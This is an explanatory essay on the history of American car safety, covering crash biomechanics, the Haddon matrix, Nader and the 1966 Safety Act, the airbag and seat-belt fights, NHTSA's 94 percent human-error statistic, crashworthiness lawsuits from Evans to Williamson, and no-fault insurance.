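Hugh DeHaven survived a serious plane crash as a pilot in the First World War and wanted to know why others had died in milder ones. In 1942 he published a study of people who had lived through falls of up to 150 feet. One woman had landed on a metal ventilator box, which crumpled under her. DeHaven concluded that the body could take enormous forces if it stopped over a long enough distance and the force spread over a wide enough area.

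A body moving at speed *v* that stops evenly over a distance *d* decelerates at *v*²/(2*d*). Someone traveling at 30 miles an hour who stops in two inches against a rigid dashboard experiences about 180 times the force of gravity. If a belt and a car front that crumples extend the stopping distance to twenty inches, the force is about 18 times gravity.

John Stapp, an Air Force doctor, tested on himself how much deceleration a person could withstand. In December 1954, at Holloman Air Force Base in New Mexico, he rode a rocket sled to 632 miles an hour and stopped in 1.4 seconds, at a peak of more than 40 times the force of gravity. He temporarily lost his sight. The Air Force had reason to care about cars as well as planes, because at the height of the Korean War it was losing more men to car accidents than to the enemy.

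At a 1966 symposium, William Haddon, a physician in New York State's health department, divided every accident into the period before the crash, the crash itself and the aftermath. He accepted that drivers had a great deal to do with whether a crash began, but argued that the car still mattered once it had begun. He estimated that badly designed steering assemblies had inflicted the fatal injuries on at least 250,000 of the half million American drivers killed up to then.

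Some people argued that crashes were too rare to design for. In late 1967, Haddon calculated in *The Pre-Crash, Crash, and Post-Crash Parts of the Highway Safety Problem* that at least one car in five would injure or kill someone inside it before it reached the junkyard, and that about one in thirty would injure or kill a pedestrian.

He later combined his three phases with the things that could contribute to harm in each, and the resulting grid became known as the Haddon matrix. Iowa DOT's *Sample Haddon Matrix Applied to Motor Vehicle Crashes* has columns for the person, the vehicle, the physical surroundings and the social surroundings. Suppose that a man who has been drinking drives home on a wet night in the early 1960s, misses a bend at 45 miles an hour and hits a utility pole:

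| | Driver | Car | Road | Law and services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crash | Drunk and tired | Worn tires | Sharp bend with no warning sign | Police seldom test drivers for alcohol |
| During the crash | Wears no belt | Steering shaft moves toward his chest; door bursts open | Rigid pole close to the pavement | No rule requires a collapsible steering column |
| After the crash | Older and in poor health | Fuel tank leaks | Far from a hospital | Ambulance crew has no first-aid training |

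The police report would cover the top left cell of the matrix and perhaps little else. The man still committed a crime, but somebody could have changed the factors in almost every other cell without first making him sober. The pole and the steering column would have been just as dangerous to a sober driver swerving to avoid a deer. Campbell similarly proposed assuming that the driver, the car and the road each cause 100 percent of accidents, then looking for the cheapest way to prevent harm.

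### Moynihan, Nader and General Motors

Daniel Patrick Moynihan, later a senator, had made much of this argument publicly in 1959. He had chaired New York State's traffic safety policy committee, and his article "Epidemic on the Highways" compared telling people to drive carefully with fighting typhoid by telling each family to boil its water. He argued that no one could reliably control eighty million drivers, but that perhaps a dozen people controlled the design of cars. Only about 1 percent of drivers used seat belts, and carmakers had refused to fit the mounts for them in every car, which would have cost about 50 cents.

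Carmakers said that safety did not sell, citing 1956, when Ford advertised a safer car and Chevrolet outsold it. Nader replied that Chevrolet outsold Ford in other years too, and that Ford's own figures showed buyers had liked the safety options. Congressman Charles Bennett made a better case for regulation by assuming the carmakers were right. If buyers would not pay for safety, any company that added it alone would lose customers to its rivals, so the government had to require it of all of them.

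Moynihan hired Nader as a part-time consultant at the Labor Department, and in November 1965 Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*. In the first chapter, he wrote that the early Chevrolet Corvair's rear end could break away in a turn and roll the car over. A federal study in 1972 found the Corvair no more likely to go out of control than comparable cars, so his most famous example was probably his weakest, but his broader argument did not depend on it. Nader told a Senate subcommittee that a civilized society should protect "even the nut behind the wheel" from dying for a moment's carelessness.

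General Motors had hired detectives to investigate Nader. They questioned his acquaintances about his private life and asked whether he was anti-Semitic, and newspapers reported that women had tried to lure him into compromising situations. On March 22, 1966, GM's president, James Roche, apologized to Nader and the Senate subcommittee in front of television cameras. The subcommittee's chairman, Abraham Ribicoff, said the detectives had charged $6,700 and found nothing. Nader's book became a bestseller.

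Congress would probably have passed some law even without the scandal. President Johnson had proposed one three weeks before the hearing, about 49,000 people had died on the roads in 1965, and deaths per mile had been rising after a long decline. But the scandal weakened the industry at a crucial moment. Carmakers first opposed any bill, then asked to let a body of state officials set the standards, and finally asked the House for mandatory ones. Time's *Autos Set for Safety* reported in September 1966 that they changed position only after realizing they were losing.

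### What the 1966 Act did

Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act on September 9, 1966, and put Haddon in charge of the agency that in 1970 became the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The Act let the federal government set safety standards for every new car. Early standards covered seat belts, door latches, windshields and energy-absorbing steering columns. Companies that discovered a safety defect had to notify owners and dealers, and in 1974 Congress required them to fix it for free, which created the modern recall.

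The Act also contained a savings clause, under which complying with a federal standard did not exempt anyone from liability under the common law. The standards were therefore a minimum, and a jury could still find that a careful manufacturer would have done more. Without the clause, a carmaker sued over a dangerous car could have argued that meeting the standard was all the law required. Another clause barred states from setting different standards, and carmakers later argued that it blocked some lawsuits too.

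Early hopes for the standards were too high. Haddon cited preliminary research that the new steering assemblies were cutting drivers' deaths and injuries by 70 to 80 percent, but a later federal evaluation found that they reduced drivers' deaths in frontal crashes by about 12 percent. Total deaths kept rising as Americans drove more, reaching 54,589 in 1972, but deaths per 100 million miles had fallen to 4.3, from 5.7 in 1965. Travelwest's *Kinetic Energy Management, Haddon’s Matrix, and Road Safety* cites an estimate that federal vehicle standards saved 328,551 lives between 1960 and 2002.

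### How belts nearly replaced the airbag

Cars now had seat belts, but most people did not wear them. Regulators therefore began work in 1969 on a rule that would in effect require airbags or belts that fastened themselves. As a stopgap, most 1974 models would not start until the people in front had buckled up. Drivers hated this so much that Congress banned the requirement within a year. General Motors offered airbags as an option from 1974 but sold few.

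In 1977 the Carter administration ordered carmakers to phase in automatic protection, starting with the 1982 models. The Reagan administration canceled the order in 1981, reasoning that it might save few lives because carmakers planned to use automatic belts that owners could detach. State Farm, an insurer with an interest in fewer injuries, sued. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), Justice White wrote for the Supreme Court that the industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag". The Court held that the cancellation was arbitrary, and that if detachable belts were the problem, NHTSA should at least have considered requiring airbags alone.

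In July 1984, Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole issued a rule requiring carmakers to phase in automatic protection, starting with the 1987 models. The requirement would lapse if, by April 1989, states with two-thirds of the country's population had passed laws making people wear seat belts. This gave carmakers a strong reason to want belt laws, and they funded a lobbying group, Traffic Safety Now, that spent tens of millions of dollars promoting them. New York passed the first such law in 1984, according to The Auto Channel (2016), and about thirty states had one by the end of the decade.

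A state's law counted toward the two-thirds only if, among other conditions, it let courts reduce an injured person's damages for not wearing a belt. If a careless driver caused an unbelted woman $100,000 in harm, and a jury decided that a belt would have prevented 40 percent of it, she would collect $60,000. The deal would have excused carmakers from installing airbags and let defendants, sometimes including carmakers, shift part of the cost of an injury to the victim.

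Many states passed belt laws that did not meet the conditions for lifting the federal requirement, and some barred juries from hearing about belts at all, so the requirement stayed. In 1991 Congress ordered airbags in all new cars by the 1998 model year. The industry supported belt laws out of self-interest, but the laws were a good idea. Belt use rose from about 14 percent in 1984 to about 42 percent in 1987.

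### The 94 percent claim

The old figure of nine in ten returned in a more official form in February 2015, when NHTSA published a two-page statistical note, *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey*. The note assigned the "critical reason" to the driver in 94 percent of crashes, to the vehicle in 2 percent, and to the environment in 2 percent. The reason was unknown in the remaining 2 percent.

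The note drew on a survey of 5,470 crashes between 2005 and 2007. According to NHTSA's manual for the data, each crash involved at least one car or other light vehicle that needed towing. Investigators went to the scene and normally chose one "critical reason" per crash, meaning the immediate reason for the event that led to the impact. This was often the last failure in a chain. In the example of the drunk driver, they would have chosen the driver and not counted his worn tires or the missing warning sign, however much those contributed.

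The categories also favored this result. The survey counted driving "too fast for the curve" as a driver's decision error, even if an engineer had designed the curve too sharp for the road's speed. Investigators did not inspect the vehicles in detail, so they mostly caught visible faults such as bad tires. The survey covered how crashes started, so it could not show why people died in them. NHTSA warned in the note that the critical reason was "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash".

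Older studies had attributed similar shares of accidents to drivers. Stanford CIS (2013) lists a British figure of 95 percent from 1980 and an American one of 99 percent from 2001. Visual Expert quotes Shinar, a researcher on another much-cited study, complaining that people cited it "for the wrong reason". His team had counted accidents that different driver behavior would have prevented. A better road might have prevented many of the same accidents, so the shares for drivers and roads could add up to more than 100 percent.

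Officials still turned the finding into "94% of serious crashes are due to human error", often while promoting self-driving cars. In Maine, someone filed NHTSA's note with the legislature to support a bill on vehicle inspections, arguing that mechanical failure caused only 2 percent of accidents. The investigators had not examined the vehicles closely enough to justify that claim.

In January 2022, Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport disasters, called the claim that human error causes 94 percent of serious crashes misleading and "dangerous." *NTSB's Homendy Calls DOT's Serious Crash Stat Misleading*, an Associated Press story in TTNews, quotes her objection that it relieved everyone else of responsibility, including the Transportation Department. NHTSA removed the statistic within days. In Streetsblog's *'It Ain't 94 Percent'*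 (2022), she agreed that road users bear some responsibility, but said that planners, engineers and regulators do too, and that a self-driving car would not simply fix the problem.

### What driver measures achieved

Critics of the three E's sometimes wrote as if nothing aimed at drivers could work. In the 1960s this was partly excusable because, as Haddon pointed out, nobody had done the research to find out. But he also said that alcohol helped cause about half of fatal crashes, and the 1968 committee warned that attention to the car could also become a distortion if it "draws attention away from the driver altogether".

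Laws that changed what drivers did worked much better than slogans. Road deaths fell from 54,052 in 1973 to 45,196 in 1974, after the oil crisis reduced driving and led to a national speed limit of 55 miles an hour. The Federal Highway Administration does not try to separate the two effects. Deaths in crashes involving a driver over today's usual alcohol limit fell from about 21,000 in 1982 to about 10,000 in 2011. Safer cars and an aging population explain part of that drop, but laws and enforcement also helped. Reviews find that police sobriety checkpoints cut alcohol-related crashes by roughly a fifth, and NHTSA credits the higher drinking age with saving about 30,000 lives since 1975. Ken Stack of General Motors, in *The Evolution of Vehicle Safety and Crashworthiness*, credited campaigners such as Mothers Against Drunk Driving with much of the progress, though he gave drivers "the primary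 responsibility" for avoiding fatal crashes.

NHTSA estimates that seat belts saved about 330,000 lives between 1960 and 2012, more than half of all the lives it credits to car safety technology over that period. But this is also the main achievement of the laws that made people buckle up, and there is no sensible way to divide the credit between the company that installed the belt and the person who wore it.

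## How did carmakers become liable for injuries in crashes they did not cause?

When a driver causes a crash and the car's design makes the injuries worse, courts have to divide responsibility between the driver and the carmaker. Until 1968, appeals courts avoided this problem by holding that the carmaker was not liable. A law review note, *"Intended Use" And The Unsafe Automobile* (1968), found that no plaintiff had ever won an appeal by arguing that a car's negligent design had added to the injuries from an accident. Two 1964 crashes involving General Motors cars led to the cases that changed this.

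### An X-shaped frame and a steering shaft

Roy Evans was driving a 1961 Chevrolet station wagon across an intersection when another car hit its left side. The side collapsed onto him and killed him. GM had built the wagon on an X-shaped frame with no steel rails along the sides. Some other cars had a "perimeter" frame with side rails, and his widow's lawyers attached a rival company's advertisement for one to their complaint. They argued that GM could foresee side collisions and that leaving out the rails exposed people in the car to an unreasonable risk.

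The trial judge dismissed the case. In *Evans v. General Motors Corporation* (1966), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Indiana, upheld the dismissal by two votes to one. GM conceded that it had to make a car fit for its purpose and free of hidden dangers. The majority held that this purpose "does not include its participation in collisions", even though GM could foresee them. The judges reasoned that GM could also foresee people driving into lakes, but nobody thought it had to fit cars with pontoons. They distinguished *MacPherson* because the defective wheel in that case had caused the accident. They wrote that requiring cars to be safe in collisions might be desirable, but that this was "a legislative function".

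The decision came about three weeks after GM's apology to Nader and five months before the 1966 Act became law.

Erling Larsen was driving a 1963 Corvair in Michigan when he had a head-on collision that hit the car's left front corner. His complaint was about the steering, not the rear suspension that Nader had attacked. A solid shaft ran from 2.7 inches ahead of the front tires to directly in front of the driver. The crash drove it backward, and the steering mechanism hit Larsen in the head. He claimed that he would have been hurt less, or not at all, in a car with a better design, not that the shaft had caused the crash.

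The trial judge followed *Evans* and ruled for GM, but the Eighth Circuit, another federal appeals court, reversed him in *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation* (1968). The judges agreed that a maker's duty covered only a product's intended use, but they thought GM had described that use too narrowly. People buy cars to travel on public roads, which they cannot do without some risk of a crash. The judges cited an estimate that between a quarter and two-thirds of all cars are at some time in an accident that injures or kills somebody. They also quoted a GM safety engineer who wrote in 1962 that two-car collisions were so statistically important that engineers had to evaluate a car's structure under those conditions.

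From this the judges concluded that a carmaker must take reasonable care to avoid exposing people to an unreasonable risk of injury in a collision. It did not have to build an accident-proof car "or even one that floats on water". GM argued that Congress had just set up an agency to decide such matters. The judges answered that the savings clause in the 1966 Act left common-law liability in place.

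GM also argued that courts should not treat carmakers as a special class. The judges agreed, which helped Larsen because courts had already become stricter with other manufacturers. *Evans* relied on a 1950 New York case in which a farm worker caught his hands in an onion-topping machine and lost his suit because the danger was obvious. *"Intended Use" And The Unsafe Automobile* points out that by the mid-1960s courts elsewhere were allowing similar claims over farm machines, and only carmakers still got much benefit from the old rule. In another case, a furniture polish maker was held liable for the death of a toddler who drank the polish, even though it was not intended for drinking.

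### How *Evans* lost

Both cases were in federal court because the parties came from different states. In such cases federal judges must apply state law, and if the state's own courts have not settled a question, the judges have to predict how those courts would answer it. So neither decision bound any state's courts, and each state could choose between them.

At first, many courts followed *Evans*. Hoenig and Werber (1971), in *Automobile Crashworthiness*, wrote that courts were rejecting the new theory "with increasing frequency" and collected published and unpublished rulings in support. Mississippi's supreme court, for instance, rejected a claim by a man whose seat had broken when another car hit his from behind. Haase (1975), in *Automobile Crashworthiness*, notes that a federal judge predicted in 1972 that Maryland would follow *Larsen*, and that a Maryland appeals court then expressly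 rejected it. The state's highest court reversed that decision in 1975.

By then most courts were moving toward *Larsen*, and in 1977 the Seventh Circuit overruled its own *Evans* decision in *Huff v. White Motor Corporation*. Jessee Huff's truck had jackknifed near Terre Haute, Indiana, and hit an overpass support. The fuel tank ruptured, and he died of his burns nine days later. The judges counted only three jurisdictions that still followed *Evans* and found no decision following it since 1969. Pennsylvania was among the last to settle the question. Its courts have explicitly allowed crashworthiness claims only since 1994, according to Jabour's *The Fair Share Act* (2013).

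The judges in *Huff* repeated the foreseeability argument and added a new reason. Indiana had since adopted strict product liability, which makes companies strictly liable for harm from dangerously defective products they sell. The official commentary on that rule treats accidental injuries as a cost of production that sellers can insure against. If that was the policy, it made little sense to excuse a carmaker because the defect did its damage after the crash began.

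Judge Pell objected that no Indiana court had gone nearly so far, and that jackknifing a truck is not using it "as intended." He thought his colleagues were deciding what the law should be, when a state procedure allowed them to ask the Indiana Supreme Court what it was. His point about the procedure was good, but his argument about intended use was weaker.

### The second collision and what a victim has to prove

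Lawyers call the impact between the car and another object the first collision. The second collision follows a fraction of a second later, when the people in the car hit the steering wheel, the dashboard or the roof. A crashworthiness suit concerns harm from the second collision, and *Larsen* limited the maker's liability to the part of the injury that a reasonable design would have prevented. GM argued that nobody could measure that part. The judges answered that juries already divided damages when both sides were at fault, and that difficulty was no reason to abandon a victim to "his dismal fate as a traffic statistic".

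Measuring the extra injury did prove difficult. In March 1970, Benjamin Huddell, a psychiatrist, ran out of gas on the Delaware Memorial Bridge. He was sitting in his stopped Chevrolet Nova with his seat belt on and his lights blinking when George Levin drove into the back of it at 50 or 60 miles an hour. Levin had only minor injuries. Huddell's neck, skeleton and internal organs were unhurt, but the back of his head struck the head restraint, which had a fairly sharp metal edge under two inches of foam, and he died the next day. The jury found Levin negligent but decided that his negligence had not caused the death, and it awarded $2,024,700 against GM alone.

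In *Huddell v. Levin*, the Third Circuit (1976) threw out the verdict and ordered a new trial. The judges thought it obvious that Levin had helped cause the death. They also held that Huddell's widow had to prove three things against GM:

1. A safer design existed and was practicable.
2. With that design, Huddell would have suffered certain injuries, or none.
3. The defective design had therefore caused an identifiable amount of extra injury.

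Her evidence about the design was strong. Her experts brought in other companies' head restraints and suggested that GM's would have been safer turned around. But they testified only that the crash would have been "survivable" with a safer restraint, and did not say how badly Huddell would have been hurt, if at all. He might have walked away or been paralyzed, and GM would owe less if he would have been badly hurt anyway.

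Many courts thought it was impossible for victims to prove exactly how much worse a defect had made their injuries. In 1998 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors that publishes influential summaries of the law called Restatements, agreed with them in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*. Under section 16, a victim must prove only that the defect was a substantial factor in making the injuries worse. The maker is then liable for just the added harm if the evidence allows a jury to separate it, and for all of the harm otherwise.

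Suppose a driver runs a red light and hits a woman whose car has a defective door latch. Her damages are $1,000,000, but would have been $300,000 with a sound latch. If her experts can prove the $300,000 figure, the maker owes $700,000 under both rules. If they can show only that the latch made her injuries worse, and not by how much, the maker owes nothing under *Huddell*. Under the Restatement it owes the full $1,000,000, including $300,000 for harm that a sound latch would not have prevented. In every case the careless driver is liable for the full $1,000,000, though the woman cannot collect it twice.

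So what the carmaker owes changes by a million dollars depending on which side bears the risk of poor evidence. The problem is common because, as FindLaw's *Enhanced Injuries and the Restatement of Torts Third* explains, a doctor has to say how the same person would have fared in a crash that never happened. The Restatement rule can make a carmaker pay too much, but under *Huddell* a carmaker can pay nothing even after a jury has found that its defect did harm. That seems the worse error, since the carmaker chose the design and usually has the crash test data.

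The driver's fault can reduce the maker's share further. In the Iowa Supreme Court's *Jahn v. Hyundai Motor Company* (2009), a driver had gone through a stop sign and hit Glen Jahn's Hyundai, whose airbag allegedly failed to open. Jahn settled with her and sued Hyundai. The court adopted the Restatement's rules and held that the jury could also compare her fault with Hyundai's. If a jury in the latch case found the driver 60 percent at fault and the maker 40 percent, and the woman had settled with the driver, this approach would give these results:

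| Rule | Experts can divide the harm | Experts cannot divide it |
|---|---|---|
| *Huddell* | $700,000 | $0 |
| Restatement, no deduction for the driver's share | $700,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Restatement, driver's 60 percent deducted | $280,000 | $400,000 |

Most states compare fault in this way, but courts in a minority of states have refused. They reason that the duty exists to protect people when somebody drives badly, so bad driving should not reduce it. They add that the maker is already paying only for the extra harm. Courts in the majority answer that carmakers pass their costs on to buyers, so careful buyers would end up paying for careless ones.

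### How much protection is enough?

Hoenig and Werber predicted that the duty would make the car industry "virtual insurers" of everyone who had a crash. Their example of a typical claim involved an eleven-year-old van that ran into the back of a truck at about 50 miles an hour. Nothing was wrong with its brakes, steering or lights, but the plaintiffs complained that its flat front gave the occupants too little protection. Hoenig and Werber thought legislatures and agencies should decide such technical questions. They also suspected that the plaintiffs' lawyers wanted a new source of fees. Hoenig later worked on Volkswagen's brief in a very similar case.

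The Fourth Circuit decided *Dreisonstok v. Volkswagenwerk, A.G.* in 1974. Terri Dreisonstok was sitting beside the driver of a Volkswagen microbus when it left the road and hit a telephone pole at about 40 miles an hour, badly injuring her leg. The microbus had its engine at the back and its front seats almost against the front panel, which left plenty of room for people or cargo in a short, cheap vehicle. The trial judge decided that the microbus should have protected its passengers as well as an ordinary car would at that speed. The plaintiffs' experts compared it with a mid-sized 1966 Ford.

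The appeals court reversed. The judges assumed that *Larsen* applied but said people had misread it. They reasoned that almost every accident is foreseeable, so foreseeability alone cannot decide what a carmaker must do. The maker has to avoid *unreasonable* risk, and judges decide what is unreasonable by weighing the likelihood and seriousness of the harm against the burden of preventing it. That burden includes cost and the loss of whatever makes the vehicle useful. A convertible will never protect people in a rollover as well as a sedan, so a court should compare it with other convertibles. Price also matters, so a Cadillac buyer can expect more protection than the buyer of an economy car.

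This is a strong answer to Hoenig and Werber. In *Wooten v. White Trucks*, another federal appeals court described *Dreisonstok* as a middle course between *Evans* and the fear that the only lawful car would resemble "a $100,000 amphibious tank". In practice, carmakers still had plenty of room to win under the new duty. GM escaped the *Huddell* verdict, at least until a new trial, and Volkswagen won *Dreisonstok* outright. The *Huddell* judges told trial courts to consider how violent the crash was, because a seat belt that fails in a crash at 5 miles an hour is probably defective, while one that fails at 100 may not be.

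But *Dreisonstok* assumes that buyers who choose a cheap or roomy vehicle accept its risks, and Dreisonstok herself was a passenger, not the buyer. The decision also compares a vehicle with others of its type, so if every maker of microbuses leaves the front seats unprotected, a victim has trouble showing that any one of them was careless. Even then, a maker must adopt a safer design if it would not substantially raise the price. Dreisonstok lost partly because her experts had not offered one that suited a microbus.

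Of Hoenig and Werber's objections, only the one about juries still holds. A regulator sets one standard for every car after tests and public comment, whereas a jury sees one injured person and one design. The next jury may see the opposite trade-off. For example, a stiffer frame may help in a side impact but hurt in a frontal one.

### People outside the car

*Larsen* mostly benefited drivers and passengers. The judges said carmakers owed the duty to the "user" of a car and "perhaps others". A federal statute of the early 1970s defined crashworthiness as the protection a vehicle gives "its passengers". The idea of a second collision fits only people inside the car, because a car usually injures a pedestrian in the first collision.

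People outside the car had lost earlier cases, including the two children who ran or cycled into parked cars. In the Seventh Circuit's *Schemel v. General Motors Corporation*, a man whose car was hit from behind by one traveling at about 115 miles an hour sued GM for building a car that could go so fast. The court ruled in 1967 that GM had no duty to build a slower car and that safety standards were a problem for legislatures. Plaintiffs therefore could not use the courts to require speed governors, which Cincinnati's voters had rejected in 1923. *Huff* overruled *Schemel* only so far as it relied on *Evans*, and treated it as a case about misuse. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, was still citing *Schemel* in a 2022 case about the design of its app.

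Some bystanders did win. In *Green v. Volkswagen of America Inc*, a federal appeals court applying Michigan law allowed a claim for a child hurt while playing near a parked Volkswagen van, reasoning that the company should have known children would play around it. Many states also let injured bystanders sue if a defect, such as bad brakes, caused the crash itself. But a pedestrian hit by a car that worked as designed, as in the situation Jain described, still had little chance of making its designer pay.

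The rules of proof probably contributed. A victim must point to a safer, practicable design, and *Dreisonstok* directs the court to compare similar vehicles. If no company designs hoods and bumpers with pedestrians in mind, the victim has no such vehicle to point to. Carmakers also had a commercial reason to protect occupants, who buy the cars, but none to protect pedestrians. Federal regulation did little to make up for this. NHTSA did not propose a standard for how hard a hood may strike a pedestrian's head until September 2024.

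### The Pinto

The best-known crashworthiness case is *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company*. In May 1972 Lilly Gray's nearly new Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway, and a Ford Galaxie hit it from behind, probably at 28 to 37 miles an hour. The Pinto's fuel tank ruptured and the car caught fire. Gray died a few days later. Her thirteen-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe burns.

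Ford had put the fuel tank behind the rear axle, where the car had little room to crumple before something punctured the tank. The plaintiffs' lawyers obtained evidence that Ford's crash tests had shown the problem. According to the appeals court, changes costing a total of $15.30 per car would have kept the tank safe if a Ford Galaxie hit the car from behind at 34 to 38 miles an hour.

In February 1978 the jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and Gray's family about $560,000. It also awarded Grimshaw $125 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. That award made the case famous, but the trial judge cut it to $3.5 million as a condition of refusing Ford a new trial. A California appeals court upheld the result in 1981.

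The popular story that Ford chose to pay for deaths because it was cheaper than fixing the Pinto is based on a document Ford prepared for federal regulators, who were considering a rule on fuel leaks in rollovers. Gary Schwartz, a law professor, examined the story in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). The document's figures covered all American cars and light trucks, did not concern rear impacts, and used the government's own estimate of the value of a life. The estimated cost was about $137 million, or $11 for each of 12.5 million vehicles. The estimated benefit was about $49.5 million, from avoiding 180 deaths at $200,000 each, 180 serious burns at $67,000 each and 2,100 burned vehicles at $700 each. The judge kept the document from the *Grimshaw* jury.

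Schwartz also thought the number of deaths was much closer to the 27 that NHTSA had counted than to the 500 or more that the magazine *Mother Jones* claimed in 1977. He found that the Pinto's overall record was about average for a small car of its time, though its record for fires after rear impacts was worse than average. He accepted that Ford had turned down safer designs partly to save money.

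His correction affects Ford's reputation more than the legal result. The jury had other evidence about the tank, and a carmaker that knowingly rejects a cheap way to prevent fires has a weak defense under almost any version of the *Larsen* duty. Schwartz discussed a harder problem. Under *Dreisonstok*, carmakers are supposed to weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent, but jurors who see a company doing this in writing, with a price on each death, are inclined to punish it.

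### When a federal standard blocks a lawsuit

Carmakers' other defense was preemption, meaning that federal law displaced state law. They relied on the clause in the 1966 Act that barred states from setting different standards, while victims relied on the savings clause. A jury that found a car defective because it had no airbag was in effect imposing a requirement that the federal government had not.

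Alexis Geier drove a 1987 Honda Accord into a tree in Washington, D.C., in 1992. She was wearing her seat belt, but the car had no airbag, and she sued Honda for not installing one. Dole's 1984 rule required automatic protection in only some 1987 cars, and carmakers could choose automatic belts instead of airbags.

In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court ruled for Honda by five votes to four. Justice Breyer, writing for the majority, reasoned from the savings clause that Congress must have expected some lawsuits to survive, so the ban on different state standards did not cover ordinary tort suits. But he held that the clause did not protect a suit that actually conflicted with a federal objective. Dole's department had deliberately sought a mixture of devices, phased in partly to avoid another public revolt like the one over the 1974 models. A duty to install airbags in every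 car would have defeated that plan. Justice Stevens, dissenting, argued that the majority had found a conflict that neither Congress nor the department's rule had stated, and had used it to take away a right that Congress had expressly preserved.

After *Geier*, carmakers argued that any federal rule offering them a choice protected them from suits over the choice they made. The Court rejected this without dissent in *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011). Thanh Williamson died in a crash in a 1993 Mazda minivan while wearing a lap belt in an inner seat of the middle row, where the federal standard allowed either a lap belt or a lap-and-shoulder belt. Her family argued that Mazda should have fitted the safer one. Breyer, again writing for the Court, found that regulators had allowed the choice mainly because they doubted that shoulder belts in those seats were worth the cost. They were not particularly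 trying to keep lap-only belts in some cars, so a lawsuit that pushed Mazda toward shoulder belts did not interfere with their goals.

A federal standard is therefore normally a minimum, as the savings clause suggests. It blocks a suit only if giving carmakers a choice was an important goal of the rule, so judges have to work out, years later, why the agency wrote the rule as it did.

### Did the lawsuits make cars safer?

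These lawsuits certainly got money to some injured people, but the evidence that they improved cars is weak, mainly because regulation began at about the same time. The first federal standards took effect in January 1968, and the court decided *Larsen* that March.

Carmakers had already changed the part that injured Larsen. Commons (1967), in *Manufacturer's Liability for an "Uncrashworthy" Automobile*, reports that they made collapsible steering columns standard on most 1967 models, after the congressional hearings and once legislation had become inevitable. The head restraint that Huddell hit was probably also there because of regulation, since Kahane's evaluation for NHTSA concluded that carmakers had installed head restraints largely in response to a federal standard. But Huddell's case shows that lawsuits can add to regulation, because a rule that requires head restraints may not catch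 every bad one.

The Pinto lawsuit's clearest contribution was probably to make Ford's test results public. Ford recalled about 1.5 million cars in June 1978, four months after the verdict, but NHTSA had been investigating since the previous year, after the *Mother Jones* article, and was about to hold a hearing. Ford had also had to meet a federal standard for fuel leaks in rear impacts since the 1977 model year.

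In *The Liability Maze* (1991), a book on the effects of liability law, the risk analyst John Graham examined a series of car-safety improvements. He found little evidence that the threat of lawsuits had been necessary for them, given regulation, consumer demand and engineers' professional standards, but thought it had sometimes led carmakers to make them sooner. In 2010 the law and economics scholars Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell reviewed the statistical research on cars and a few other products and concluded that nobody had shown that liability had a significant effect on safety. John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied that safety was only one of the law's purposes, and that people injured by a defective product are entitled to hold its maker to account.

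Any effect of *Larsen* on car safety would be hard to measure because carmakers sell much the same car in every state. States adopted *Larsen* in different years, which would normally let researchers compare early and late adopters. But a driver in Mississippi, where the courts had followed *Evans*, got whatever protection GM built in because it feared a jury in Michigan.

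## What happened when insurers paid without asking who was at fault?

Most crashes involve no defect in the car, so most injured people could sue only the other driver, who might have no money. Gifford reports figures that a committee of judges, lawyers and law professors at Columbia University published in 1932. Among victims left with a permanent disability, 4 percent received nothing when the driver was insured, compared with 79 percent when the driver was not. When the victim died, the payment covered medical and funeral costs in 77 percent of insured cases and 7 percent of uninsured ones.

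### Compulsory insurance and the Columbia plan

From 1927 Massachusetts required car owners to carry liability insurance, which pays other people for harm the owner's driving causes. No other state followed for nearly thirty years. Most passed weaker "financial responsibility" laws, which required owners either to buy insurance or to show that they could pay a claim, and 29 jurisdictions had one by 1935. Many of these laws applied only after a driver had already caused an accident, so the first victim could still go unpaid. Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, count 22 states with compulsory insurance by 1975 and 45 by 1997.

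Insurance meant there was money to collect, but victims still had to prove that the driver had been careless, and in most states they could recover nothing if they had been even slightly careless themselves. The Columbia committee proposed dropping the question of fault. It borrowed the idea from workers' compensation, under which an employer pays fixed benefits for almost any injury at work and the worker gives up the right to sue. Under the committee's plan, every car owner would carry a policy that paid limited benefits for injury or death regardless of fault, and an administrative agency would handle the claims.

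A lawyer for the casualty insurers' association criticized the plan in print within months, and no state adopted the plan. Saskatchewan introduced a similar scheme in 1946.

### Keeton and O'Connell's compromise

The law professors Robert Keeton and Jeffrey O'Connell revived the idea in 1965 with their book *Basic Protection for the Traffic Victim*. Under their plan, insurers would pay everyone's basic losses without asking about fault. Their main change was that badly hurt people, but no one else, could still sue the driver who hit them.

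Congress ordered the Department of Transportation to study the problem in 1968, and the results helped the reformers. Car insurance had repaid only about a fifth of the $5.1 billion lost through deaths and serious injuries in 1967. But people with trivial injuries often collected several times what they had lost, because overpaying a small claim cost an insurer less than fighting it. Injured people received 42 cents of each dollar that Americans paid in premiums. Much of the rest went to lawyers, insurance agents and the insurers' own staff. Accident cases also took up 17 percent of the courts' time.

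### How a no-fault claim works

No-fault insurance pays the insured's own losses no matter who caused the crash, in exchange for limits on lawsuits. The policy covers the driver, passengers, and any pedestrian the car hits. It pays medical bills and lost wages up to a fairly modest limit, but nothing for pain and suffering. A man hit while crossing in the middle of the block might have received nothing under the old rules, but no-fault insurance would at least pay his hospital bill.

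Some states let victims sue for pain and suffering only if their medical bills exceed a fixed sum, called a monetary threshold. Others set a verbal threshold, a description that the injury must fit. Michigan's requires death, serious impairment of a body function or permanent serious disfigurement. About ten more states passed "add-on" laws, which provided no-fault insurance without limiting lawsuits.

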